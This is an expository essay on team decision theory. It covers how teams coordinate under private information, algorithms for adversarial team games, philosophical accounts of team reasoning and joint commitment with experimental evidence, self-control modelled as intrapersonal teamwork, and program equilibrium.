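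The coordinator chooses a policy for the members, although she knows no more than any of them and usually less. She responds to public news as it arrives, as an ordinary person would. But she treats private signals as an updateless agent does, by deciding what a member should do for every signal the member might have received. Ana may know that her coin landed heads, but the coordinator chose Ana's instructions by also considering what Ana would have done on tails.

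This limits how much work the method can save. If Ana and Ben have no common information, as in the original coin game and Witsenhausen's problem, the coordinator has to choose the whole plan at the start. Her task also grows quickly with the amount of private information. A member with ten possible private signals and two actions has 1,024 possible rules, so two such members have over a million possible pairs of rules.

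In *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, Heymann and Lanctot (2025) propose a different approach, similar to teaching a child a card game by first playing with all the cards face up. Their algorithm lets each member's policy depend on information the member won't really have, but penalizes it for doing so. They measure this dependence by comparing the policy with its average over the situations the member cannot tell apart. The method lets them use a standard learning algorithm that normally requires perfect recall, and it improved results in several of their experiments.

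### Why an opponent makes a shared coin valuable

A team that faces only chance, like the person choosing passwords, doesn't need to randomize, but a team with an opponent may have to be unpredictable. Suppose Ana and Ben face the forgetful footballer's problem as two people. Each chooses Left or Right while an opponent guesses their side. They score 1 if their choices match and the opponent guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise.

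Suppose first that they randomize separately, with Ana choosing Left with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*. Their expected score is *pq* if the opponent guesses Right and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent guesses Left. The product of these two scores is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller score is at most 1/4. They can guarantee 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin. If they instead toss a single fair coin beforehand and both follow it, they guarantee 1/2, as the footballer did.

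The gap widens as the team grows. If ten people all have to match, a shared coin still guarantees 1/2, but separate coins guarantee only 1/1,024.

With a shared coin, the score Ana and Ben can guarantee also equals the score the opponent can hold them to, which is 1/2. When they randomize separately, they can guarantee only 1/4, yet the opponent still cannot guarantee holding them below 1/2. Even if the opponent guesses at random, they can both choose Left and score half the time. Under the *minimax theorem*, these two guarantees are equal in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that team games have no such theorem.

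In *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues study teams that can agree on tactics before play but cannot communicate during it, such as the defenders in bridge or players who collude at poker. Before each game, the team draws a joint plan at random, and each member follows their part. Members need no extra incentive because they share the winnings.

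The team must keep the draw secret from the opponent, and can then use it to hide other information too. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Ana sees a random bit and publicly announces 0 or 1. Ben and an opponent then guess the bit, and the team wins if Ben is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared secret, Ben learns nothing from the announcement that the opponent doesn't also learn, and the team can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time. But Ana and Ben can secretly toss a coin beforehand and agree that she will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Ben then always knows the bit, while the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time.

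### Turning a team game into a two-player game

There are fast methods for solving two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but they usually require perfect recall. A team treated as one player usually lacks perfect recall, as the bridge partnership did. Researchers have therefore looked for equivalent games in which the team's single player forgets nothing.

Farina and colleagues do this for a team of two by adding an opening move that selects the first member's entire plan. After that, only the second member and the opponent make choices. The new game needs a separate copy of the remaining play for every plan the first member might have. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) instead adapts the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues to play against the opponent. The opponent sees the members' public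 actions but not the rules behind them, so the coordinator can choose rules at random and keep the choice secret, as Ana and Ben did with their coin. The converted game may still be exponentially larger than the original.

The 2026 paper by Carminati and colleagues reduces this growth by merging situations. Different sequences of rules and observations can leave the coordinator with the same possibilities to consider, and how she got there no longer matters. Merging these cases turns a tree into a smaller network. If the original game has *N* positions and at most *b* actions at each, the network has at most

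$$N(b+1)^{k+1}$$

links for each side. Here *k* measures how unequally information is spread within a team, and is roughly the number of private situations its members might be in, given what they all know. If everyone on a team knows the same things, *k* is 1. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so *k* can reach 2,652 for a team of two, which makes the bound astronomically large.

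The paper tests the method on small games, including the simplified poker games Kuhn and Leduc. The table compares the new method with *column generation* on games in which two players team up against a third. Column generation starts with a short list of joint plans and keeps adding the one that would help the team most. The times include setting up the problem and solving it to within 0.0001.

| Game | Positions | *k* | Links in the team's network | New method | Column generation |
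|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 15,564,765 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | not completed | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 3,486,091 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4,183,685 | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13,749,608 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

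The new method is much faster when teammates have little private information, even if the game is long. Kuhn poker has few positions, but with 8 or 12 ranks each player could hold many different cards, and the coordinator's rule must cover every one. Merging makes a large difference even in Kuhn poker. With 8 ranks, the tree has about 618 million positions before merging.

No conversion can make every team game easy to solve. The same paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the computation's dependence on *b* cannot be removed entirely, even for a team with no opponent. Deciding whether a team can reach a given score against a single opponent is NP-complete, whether teammates randomize together or separately. If the opponent is also a team, the problem is probably harder still, especially when teammates have to randomize separately.

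These methods also assume that the team's members agree on how likely each state of the world is. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) studies a game of capture the flag in which the defenders know where their flag is and the attackers have only a list of possible places. It looks for policies with the smallest *maximum regret*, which doesn't require a prior. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the flag's true location. Suppose there are two possible places. If all the attackers go to one of them, they capture the flag 90% of the time if it is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. If they split up, they capture it 60% of the time in either case. Going to one place risks a regret of 80 percentage points, while splitting up limits it to 30, so minimizing maximum regret favors splitting up. Attackers who were 80% sure of the flag's location would do better on average to go there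 together, with a 74% chance of capturing it. But they can choose that plan by expected utility only if they agree on where the flag probably is.

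## Can people act as one agent without a binding agreement?

The teams that Marschak and Radner studied can agree on a plan before anyone acts. Ana and Ben cannot, because they sit in separate rooms while each chooses High or Low. Yet people in their position nearly always choose High. Gold and Sugden report that when Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two games like Ana and Ben's, 54 chose High each time. High was worth ten times as much as Low in one game and only a ninth more in the other.

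### Why best replies do not lead to High

In standard game theory, a rational player picks the best reply to what she expects the other player to do, so Ana needs some idea of what Ben will choose. She knows he is rational too, but from this she can infer only that he will pick a best reply to what he expects from her. To work out what he expects, she would have to know what she is going to choose, which is what she was trying to decide.

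Ana might assign equal probability to Ben's two choices, since she has no reason to expect one over the other. High is then worth 1 to her and Low is worth 1/2, so she chooses High. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why this argument fails between players who know each other to be rational. Ben can follow the same argument and predict that Ana will choose High. He will then choose High for certain, so Ana was wrong to give his two choices equal probability.

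The fact that High/High stands out as the best cell in the table also doesn't by itself give Ana a reason to choose High. She has a reason only if she expects Ben to choose High too, and he is in the same position. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the extra principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The principle gives the right answer but doesn't explain it, and Harsanyi later abandoned it because of an argument by Robert Aumann.

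In Aumann's argument, two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0. A hunter who chases hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both chase hares. Suppose they agree beforehand to hunt the stag, with no penalty for breaking the agreement. Each wants the other to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do himself, since he gets 9 instead of 0 if he hunts the stag and 8 instead of 7 if he chases hares. He would have made the agreement in either case, so the other hunter learns nothing from it about what he will do.

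### Choosing one's part in the best combination

*Team reasoning* means working out the best combination of actions for the group and then doing one's part of it. Gold and Sugden write it as an argument that each member can go through alone:

1. I belong to a group *S*.
2. Every member of *S* identifies with *S*.
3. Every member of *S* wants the value of *U* to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions, *A*, gives *U* a higher value than any other.

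Therefore, "I should choose my component of A."

The last three premises must also be common knowledge in the group, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In High/Low, *U* is the payoff that Ana and Ben share and *A* is High/High, so Ana concludes that she should choose High. Under best-reply reasoning, she could conclude this only if she expected Ben to choose High too. Team reasoning removes that condition, and from the same premises she can work out that Ben will reach the matching conclusion.

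In a team of one, the second premise is only that the person regards herself as an agent, and the conclusion is that she should do whatever best achieves what she wants.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can argue that "I" do best by defecting and also that "we" do better if both cooperate. Gold and Sugden think both arguments are valid but that nobody can consistently accept the premises of both. Instrumental reasoning, which is about how to achieve a goal, presupposes an agent whose goal it is, and the two arguments presuppose different agents. A person may feel drawn to both arguments, but she cannot use instrumental reasoning to choose between them, just as someone unsure what she wants cannot use it to decide what her goals should be.

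People can also coordinate without reasoning as a team. Suppose two people want the same piece of land. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands it all and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they fight, each loses 5. By custom, the first person always demands and the second always backs down, so each does the best they can given what they expect the other to do. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller analyse a collective intention as an intention to do one's own part, together with suitable beliefs about what the other will do and believe. This arrangement seems to fit their analysis, though neither person is trying to achieve anything for the pair. Gold and Sugden would instead identify collective intentions by the reasoning that produces them.

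### Changing the payoffs and changing the agent

One might think that Ana and Ben only need to care about each other. Suppose each puts weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on the other's. In High/Low both always receive the same amount *x*, so the new payoff is

$$\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x=x$$

and the table stays as it was. A dislike of inequality changes nothing either, because no cell contains any. A wish to return kindness does not rule out Low/Low, since a player who answers Low with Low is already doing the most she can for the other. What has to change is the unit of agency, from each player to the pair.

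The same distinction matters in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gold and Sugden's example, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. Now suppose that both players care only about the average of their two payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
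|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 8 | 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5 | 6 |

This is a High/Low game, except that a mismatch is worth 5 instead of 0. If Ana expects Ben to defect, she does better for the pair by defecting too. Two unselfish people can therefore both defect out of concern for each other. If they choose as a pair, they compare all four cells and pick the one worth 8.

Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, uses Bacharach's terms *team benefactor* and *team reasoner*. A team benefactor asks what she should do for the group, while a team reasoner asks what the group should do. Sometimes benefactors can reach the best outcome for the group without team reasoning. In Osborne's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two suspects' average payoff is 2 if both stay quiet, 1.5 if one informs and 1 if both do. A suspect who cares about the average will stay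 quiet whatever he expects the other to do.

### When some people think only for themselves

In *restricted team reasoning*, the team reasoners know who is not one of them and choose the combination of their own actions that is best for the whole group, given what the others will do. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. If Ana knows that Ben will defect, she defects too, because the average is then 6 instead of 5. But suppose two suspects each get 1 if both inform, while a lone informer gets 3 and the one who stays quiet gets 0. A suspect who reasons this way stays quiet even when he knows that the other will inform, because the average is then 1.5 instead of 1.

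*Circumspect team reasoning* covers uncertainty. Suppose each player independently has a chance *w* of thinking as "we", and anyone who does not will defect. The team reasoners choose a protocol, which says what each player should do if he or she turns out to be one of them. If the protocol tells both to cooperate, both do so with probability *w*², exactly one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and neither does with probability (1 − *w*)². The expected average payoff is

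$$8w^2+5\cdot 2w(1-w)+6(1-w)^2=4w^2-2w+6$$

A protocol of defection always gives 6. Cooperation is better when

$$4w^2-2w=2w(2w-1)>0$$

which requires *w* to be above 1/2. Telling only one of them to cooperate gives 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*, which is never better than 6.

Members do not need to know who the others are, as long as each knows how any other member would reason. Gold and Sugden compare the group to an underground organisation in which a recruit may know only a few comrades by name but knows that every recruit has taken the same oath.

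What is best for the group can still be bad for the members who cooperate. A player who cooperates gets 8 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 8*w*, where *w* is the probability that the other player cooperates. If *w* is 0.6, the protocol raises the average payoff to 6.24, but a player who cooperates can expect only 4.8, when defecting would have guaranteed her 6. Cooperating gives her an expected payoff of at least 6 only if *w* is at least 3/4.

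### Where the "we" comes from

The game theorist Michael Bacharach held that whether a person thinks as "we" depends on her *frame*, the concepts she uses to understand her situation. He compared this to seeing the same drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. He thought people are more likely to adopt the "we" frame when they notice that they could get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Both High/Low and the Prisoner's Dilemma have such an equilibrium, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player may also notice that the other could double-cross her, which makes the "we" frame less likely.

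Bacharach's theory could explain why people disagree so much about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 40% and 50% of players typically cooperate when they play it once, anonymously and for money. On his view, cooperators and defectors both choose rationally given how they frame the game. People can influence each other's frames, for example by asking "Would you like to dance?", but a person can't compare frames and then adopt the more useful one, because whatever she uses to compare them already belongs to some frame.

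Robert Sugden makes team reasoning a matter of choice and of assurance. A person may decide to endorse it, but her decision has no effect on what she does until she has reason to believe that the others have endorsed it too. Gold and Sugden liken this to signing an international treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Assurance can come from experience. If strangers generally give directions when asked, each person has evidence that the others are doing their part. (The philosopher Margaret Gilbert bases groups on public commitments instead.)

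Sugden also requires that everyone benefit, so his team reasoners would not accept an expected payoff of 4.8 for the sake of the average. In later work he measures the benefit against what each player could guarantee alone. In High/Low each player can guarantee only 0, so even a convention of choosing Low, which gives each player 1, counts as a solution. Gold and Colman point out that this version no longer explains why people should choose High.

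Others have argued that reason or morality determines which group we should act with. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan held that everyone ought to cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best consequences given what the unwilling will do. This is restricted team reasoning with all of humanity as the group. On this view, a suspect should stay quiet even when the other is sure to inform, if the total payoff measures how good the result is.

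The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should also say what the unit of agency ought to be. In her view, we should ask which units are possible and choose the one that best achieves our goals. For example, an individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone.

In the chapter *Team Reasoning*, Gold reads Hurley's proposal in two ways and sees a problem with each. If the goals are the individual's own, it is unclear why they should take priority once we accept that groups can be agents too. If they are moral goals that hold for everyone, Hurley has given us a reason to join a group, but it comes from ethics rather than instrumental rationality. Bardsley adds that someone who wonders "should I ask what I should do, or what we should do?" is already asking as an individual.

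### Testing team reasoning against its rivals

Almost everyone chooses High, but this does not show that they reason as a team. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016), a survey of the evidence, presents *cognitive hierarchy theory* as the main rival explanation. This theory assumes that some people choose at random, that others give the best reply to random choice, and that a third group gives the best reply to the second. A person who expects the other player to choose at random picks High, and anyone who expects the other player to pick High does the same. Game theorists reject the assumption of random choice for fully rational players, but it may still describe how real people think.

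Bardsley and colleagues (2010) therefore tested games in which the theories make different predictions, in one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. In one game, two players each chose one of four options that differed only in their payoffs. If they chose the same option, they each got 10 for any of the first three or 9 for the fourth. Otherwise they got nothing. Against a random partner, each of the first three is worth 2.5 on average and the fourth is worth 2.25, so cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that only random choosers will pick the fourth. A team reasoner notices that the pair has no way to coordinate on one of the first three. If each picks one of those at random, they match a third of the time and get 3.33 each on average. The fourth is the only option with its payoff, so they can both identify it and get 9 each by choosing it.

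The results from Amsterdam favoured team reasoning and those from Nottingham favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced the players. The Amsterdam tasks involved finding the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites.

Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden (2013) used eleven games in which two players each chose one of three slices of a pie and got paid only if they chose the same slice. The first two slices were mirror images or gave identical payoffs, so team reasoning predicted that players would choose the third. The table shows each player's payoff for each slice in six of the games.

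| First slice | Second slice | Third slice | Chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 11, 11 | 99% |
| 9, 11 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 86% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 30% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |

The second and third rows are hard for cognitive hierarchy theory to explain. A player who expects random choice chooses the slice that pays her most, which is never the third, and a player who anticipates this has no reason to choose the third either. But few players chose the third slice in the last two rows, where it is unique but pays less. Each theory accounts for seven of the eleven games, and three games fit both.

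Karpus and Gold suggest that team reasoners may first discard outcomes that offer less mutual benefit, then look for one that stands out among the rest. In the fifth row, team reasoners would discard the third slice because both players prefer either of the others. This would explain three more games, though Karpus and Gold proposed it after seeing the results.

Andrew Colman and colleagues tested games with a single equilibrium that was not the best outcome for the pair. In one of them, both players had the same three options, and each player's own payoff was as follows:

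| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D | Other player chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose C** | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| **You choose D** | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| **You choose E** | 5 | 9 | 6 |

Best-reply reasoning leads to E/E, but C/C is best for the pair. In four of the five games, slightly more than half of the players chose the team's best option, and in the fifth 86% did. Sugden suggested that a population would behave this way if 50% were team reasoners, 40% chose the best reply to a random choice, and 10% chose at random. In the game above, the 40% would choose D, and about 53% of the population would choose C.

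Some later studies use more direct tests. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule designed games to separate team reasoning from best replies to random choice, including a risky one in which players could lose money. The results ruled out best replies to random choice as an explanation. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) found a relationship between how strongly people identify with their group and how well they coordinate. This fits Bacharach's theory, but identifying with a group can also make people fonder of its members and more confident that they will cooperate. Gold notes that it is hard to tell which of these effects changes what people do.

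Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players bargain without communicating, by claiming discs laid out between them. Claiming every disc was the best choice whatever the other player did, so best-reply models predicted that everyone would do it. Team reasoning predicted that each player would claim only a particular share. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, and a majority did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that team reasoning predicted, and players were more likely to claim the discs nearer to them. Players could also have left some discs unclaimed out of generosity, but generosity alone wouldn't let them coordinate on which discs to leave for each other.

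### Is a cooperating team still in a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In game theory, payoffs are supposed to include everything that affects a player's choice, such as guilt and concern for others. If Ana would defect knowing that Ben will cooperate, and would also defect knowing that he will defect, then she should defect whatever she believes he will do. If she cooperates, we must have written down the wrong payoffs for her.

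Gold and Sugden accept that payoffs represent what a player is trying to achieve, but they deny that the player must be an individual. On their reading, the numbers 10, 8, 6 and 0 describe what Ana wants if she thinks of herself as a separate agent. If she thinks of herself as part of a pair, the relevant payoffs are the pair's.

Petersson concedes more to Binmore, agreeing that a pair choosing among all four combinations is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so thinking as "we" replaces the game instead of solving it. Promises and penalties also replace the game, but by changing what each individual wants. Thinking as "we" can leave those individual payoffs as they were. The difference is clear in High/Low, where the players already want the same thing. Binmore's method of correcting the payoffs has nothing to correct, yet best-reply reasoning still doesn't single out High.

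### Does anyone need to join the team?

Even if team reasoning is valid for team members, an individual may ask why she should become one. Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, argues that Hurley fails to give her a reason, because she can get the benefits without joining. Browne also argues more generally that the conditions that would make joining rational also make it unnecessary. Suppose Ana should join only if she can count on Ben to choose High. If she can count on that, High is already her best reply as an individual.

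This argument is strong if Ana's confidence comes from a message or from years of watching people choose High. But if her only grounds are that Ben thinks as "we", she can do without team reasoning only because he uses it. If neither of them uses it, they can still both choose High because each falsely believes that the other does. Some defenders of team reasoning say that a member is entitled to expect the same reasoning from other members without evidence about them. Browne's dilemma would then not arise, but it is hard to see what would justify such an expectation.

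In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs to join the team to have a reason to cooperate, even if she is confident that the other player will cooperate. If Ana is sure that Ben will cooperate, she can get 10 by defecting and only 8 by cooperating, so as an individual she has no reason to cooperate. This also makes Hurley's proposal difficult to defend, because Ana does best by her own goals if Ben joins the team and she doesn't.

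Bacharach and Sugden can accept this, because neither claims that instrumental rationality requires anyone to join a team. Gold and Colman add that the individual's point of view needs a defence too. If it has priority because individuals make the choices, then a time-slice of a person has an even stronger claim to priority, since every choice happens at a particular moment. Yet most people think a person's good over her whole life matters more than what she wants at one moment.

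## Can a person be a team, and can a promise create one?

The philosopher Natalie Gold applies team reasoning to a single person by treating the person's time-slices as the members of a team. A slice usually asks "What should I do now?", but it can also ask "What should I, the person over time, do?" and then do its part. If this works, team reasoning could explain how people keep to plans without ropes or fines. Commitment might also explain how teams form, because people often form groups by making commitments to each other.

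### Jo's examination

In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold discusses a student called Jo, who can study or rest on each of the two days before an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 3 units on the day she does it. On the third day, the exam gives her 10 units if she studied twice, 5 if once and 0 if never. Each day's Jo cares about all three days but gives her own day double weight. If Jo studies on both days, the first day's Jo values the result at 2 × (−3) − 3 + 10 = 1. The table gives the values for the first day's Jo and then the second's.

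| | Second day: study | Second day: rest |
|---|---|---|
| **First day: study** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First day: rest** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second Jo does better by resting, whatever the first one did. The first Jo foresees this and rests too, although each would prefer that they both studied.

A slice that identifies with the whole person gives every day the same weight. Studying twice is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, studying once is worth 2 and never studying is worth 0, so each Jo studies. But Gold points out that this makes team reasoning unnecessary. A day of study adds 5 and subtracts 3, so anyone who weighs the days equally will study whatever the other slices do. Equal weighting also leaves out the common feeling that there is no point in starting a diet you expect to abandon.

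Gold therefore changes the example so that Jo passes, and gets the 10, only if she studies on both days. The total is now 4 if both slices study, −3 if only one does and 0 if neither does. For the person as a whole, this is a High/Low game with a penalty for a mismatch. If *p* is the probability that tomorrow's Jo will also identify with the whole person, today's Jo should study when

$$4p-3(1-p)>0$$

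which requires *p* to be above 3/7. Gold thinks many temptations look like this to the people who face them. A dieter wants to fit into a dress, and skipping one dessert achieves nothing unless she also skips enough of the others.

Even here, equal concern for every day may be enough. The second Jo remembers what the first one did. If the first studied, a second Jo who weighs the days equally compares 4 with −3 and studies too, and the first can foresee this. Slices with good memories and a single ranking can solve the problem one choice at a time, like any agent with perfect recall. Jo's behaviour therefore changes because she stops giving her own day double weight. Team reasoning suggests she might stop because she no longer thinks of today's Jo as the agent whose aims count.

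### What to tell someone who reconsiders

In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) compares this account with its rivals using a more ordinary temptation. A woman decides to eat just one biscuit with her coffee. She knows that after the first she will want another, and that she will later regret eating it. A friend then offers her a second.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that a resolution works by keeping a person from reconsidering. The woman who has resolved not to eat second biscuits says "No" without weighing the matter, and this is rational if standing firm reflects habits that are reasonable for her to have. But Holton accepts that if she does reconsider, it would be rational for her to change her mind. Gold adds that it is hard to avoid reconsidering, because as soon as the woman remembers her resolution, she can infer that she probably now wants a second biscuit.

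Michael Bratman, who defended planning partly by appeal to future regret, has more to offer someone who has reconsidered. In Bratman (2017), *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, a person governs herself at a given moment by acting on her own view at that moment. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each moment, and her plans must also connect her choices. Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully but does not govern himself, because the ropes prevent him from acting on his own view.

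The woman with the biscuits seems to fail either way. If she refuses the second one, she acts against her present judgment, and if she eats it, she breaks with her plan. Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing herself over time, for its own sake. If she cares enough, her present judgment can shift back towards the plan, and she can refuse the biscuit without acting against that judgment. If other things matter more to her, her judgment will not shift. Bratman thinks people have good reasons to care about governing themselves, but not that rationality requires it.

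On Gold's account, the woman can reconsider whether to eat a second biscuit and still refuse it, even if she has no special concern for self-government. Eating it is best for her present time-slice, but she can ask instead what is best for her as a person over time. Her ranking as that person has not changed, so refusing still ranks higher.

Her resolution is still useful. Gold compares it to the instructions of a football coach, who works out a plan so that each player needs to know only his own part. An earlier slice works out the best plan, and a later slice that identifies with the person can remember and follow it without repeating the work. Remembering the plan may also prompt the later slice to think of herself as a person with a past and a future. Gold notes in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* that the best plan for the whole person may include occasional indulgences.

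### Teammates who cannot respond

McClennen describes resolve as a fair bargain between a person's successive selves. Bratman objects that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other, and the earlier self is gone by the time the later one keeps or breaks the agreement. Gold also doubts that ideas of reciprocity suit a single person.

Team reasoning does not depend on reciprocity. On the second day, Jo takes yesterday's work as a fact and asks which choice now would be best for the person, rather than studying to repay the first day's Jo. If anything, her task is easier than Ana's or Ben's, because she already knows what her teammate did. The first day's Jo carries all the risk, since she must study before she knows whether anyone will finish the job.

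One-way influence also occurs between people. Bratman mentions the builders of a medieval cathedral. Each generation affected what later ones could do but could not affect earlier ones, yet it makes sense to say that they built the cathedral together.

McClennen's account also had trouble with whether the slices are separate agents or stages of one agent. Gold replies that they can be both. Each slice is a separate chooser from the earlier ones, and her preferences replace theirs. But she is also part of the person, and she can adopt the person's ranking without having agreed to anything. Gold likens her to a government that can repeal its predecessors' laws but is supposed to act for the whole nation.

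### Why should the present self join?

Gold accepts that instrumental reasoning cannot show why a slice should identify with the person, just as it could not settle the choice between "I" and "we" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Restraint might be defended on the grounds that the person as a whole gains more from it than her present self loses. But if her present self ought to be impartial between the moments of her own life, it is unclear why she may favour her own life over other people's. This argument implies that she should join whichever unit would do the most good, which is Hurley's position, and that unit may not be the individual.

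Gold suggests looking for reasons outside decision theory. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that our projects give us reason to regard our future selves as ourselves, since nobody can complete a long project in a moment. This is a good reason for someone who already has such projects. But some projects need a group, so the same argument could also give that person reason to identify with a group. A slice who eats the second biscuit and doesn't care about tomorrow may be living badly, but she isn't mistaken about how to get what she wants.

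Some evidence suggests that identification affects what people do. Gold cites Daniel Bartels and colleagues, who found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more willing to wait for rewards, and that strengthening this feeling makes people more patient. This fits the team account, but people who feel connected to their future selves may simply care about them more. Gold also points to borderline personality disorder, whose symptoms can include both an unstable sense of self and harmful impulsiveness. The view that self-control depends only on how people describe their options does not explain why these symptoms would occur together.

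### "I will if you will"

People who want to become a "we" often do it by committing themselves to each other. Margaret Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". In one of her examples, which appears in *intuitions about joint commitment*, two people are hiking up a hill, and one of them, Ned, has privately decided not to go to the top. When they meet Pam and she asks how far they intend to go, the other hiker says they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true because Ned cannot cancel their intention by himself.

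According to Bratman (2008), Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic idea that we cannot break down into individual commitments. A joint commitment also creates obligations, so each hiker can hold the other to account. Ned's case suggests that the commitment can last, and the hikers can still share an intention, even when only one of them wants to carry it out.

The philosopher Martin Hollis, whom Gold and Sugden list with Gilbert among the theorists of team agency, expected more from joining a group. He drew on Rousseau's theory of the social contract, in which forming a political community produces a "remarkable change in man". In this view, a citizen asks what is good for all rather than merely keeping a bargain. Gold uses the same phrase to describe what happens when a time-slice identifies with the person. But people can sign a contract without undergoing such a change.

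In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) tries to build a joint decision out of individual ones. This is difficult because an intention settles a question. If I have already settled that we will lift the sofa, you have nothing left to decide. But if each of us decides only whether to lift our own end, neither of us has decided that we will lift the sofa.

Velleman's solution is an exchange in which I say "I'll go for a walk if you will" and you reply "Then I will." Following an earlier suggestion of Gilbert's, he holds that each person's commitment should depend on the other's commitment, not on the other's action. If each of us would start walking only after the other had started, we would both stay at home. "I will if you will" therefore means roughly "I'm willing if you're willing." By saying it, I supply the willingness you were waiting for, and your reply supplies yours.

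The words can also help cause the walk. Velleman imagines someone in an armchair who announces "I'm going out for a walk" because he knows he would otherwise stay there. He then gets up partly to avoid having spoken falsely. In the exchange between two people, neither statement has this force alone, because if you never reply, I can stay at home without having said anything false. Once you reply, we both have to walk to make our words true. Each of us has therefore helped settle what both will do, whereas if we had said "I'm going for a walk" and "So am I", each of us would have settled only what we ourselves would do.

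Abraham Roth objects that such intentions are circular. If I intend to walk only if you intend to, and you intend to only if I do, then I intend to walk only if I intend to walk, which doesn't settle whether I intend to walk. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, answers by making the condition part of what each of us intends. I already intend *to walk if you intend likewise*, and you have a matching intention. Both intentions exist from the start, and each meets the condition that puts the other into effect.

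Promises may work in a similar way. Brendan de Kenessey argues that when I promise you something, I am proposing that we decide together that I will do it. On this view, even a one-sided promise involves a small joint decision about only one person's action. Velleman says that two people who make up their minds jointly do not acquire a joint mind. The decision also lasts only as long as they remember it and want to carry it out.

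### Programs that read each other

The same idea has an exact form in game theory that doesn't rely on people's reluctance to speak falsely. Each player submits a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) formalized it in *Program Equilibrium*.

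Suppose Ana and Ben again face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. Each can submit this program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both submit it, the texts match and both cooperate. The table compares Ana's payoffs for this program, here called Match, and two simpler ones.

| | Ben: Match | Ben: always cooperate | Ben: always defect |
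|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: Match** | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| **Ana: always cooperate** | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Ana: always defect** | 6 | 10 | 6 |

If Ben submits Match, Ana gets 8 by submitting it too. If she submits any other program, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 6. The same is true for Ben, so both submitting Match is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz says this gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

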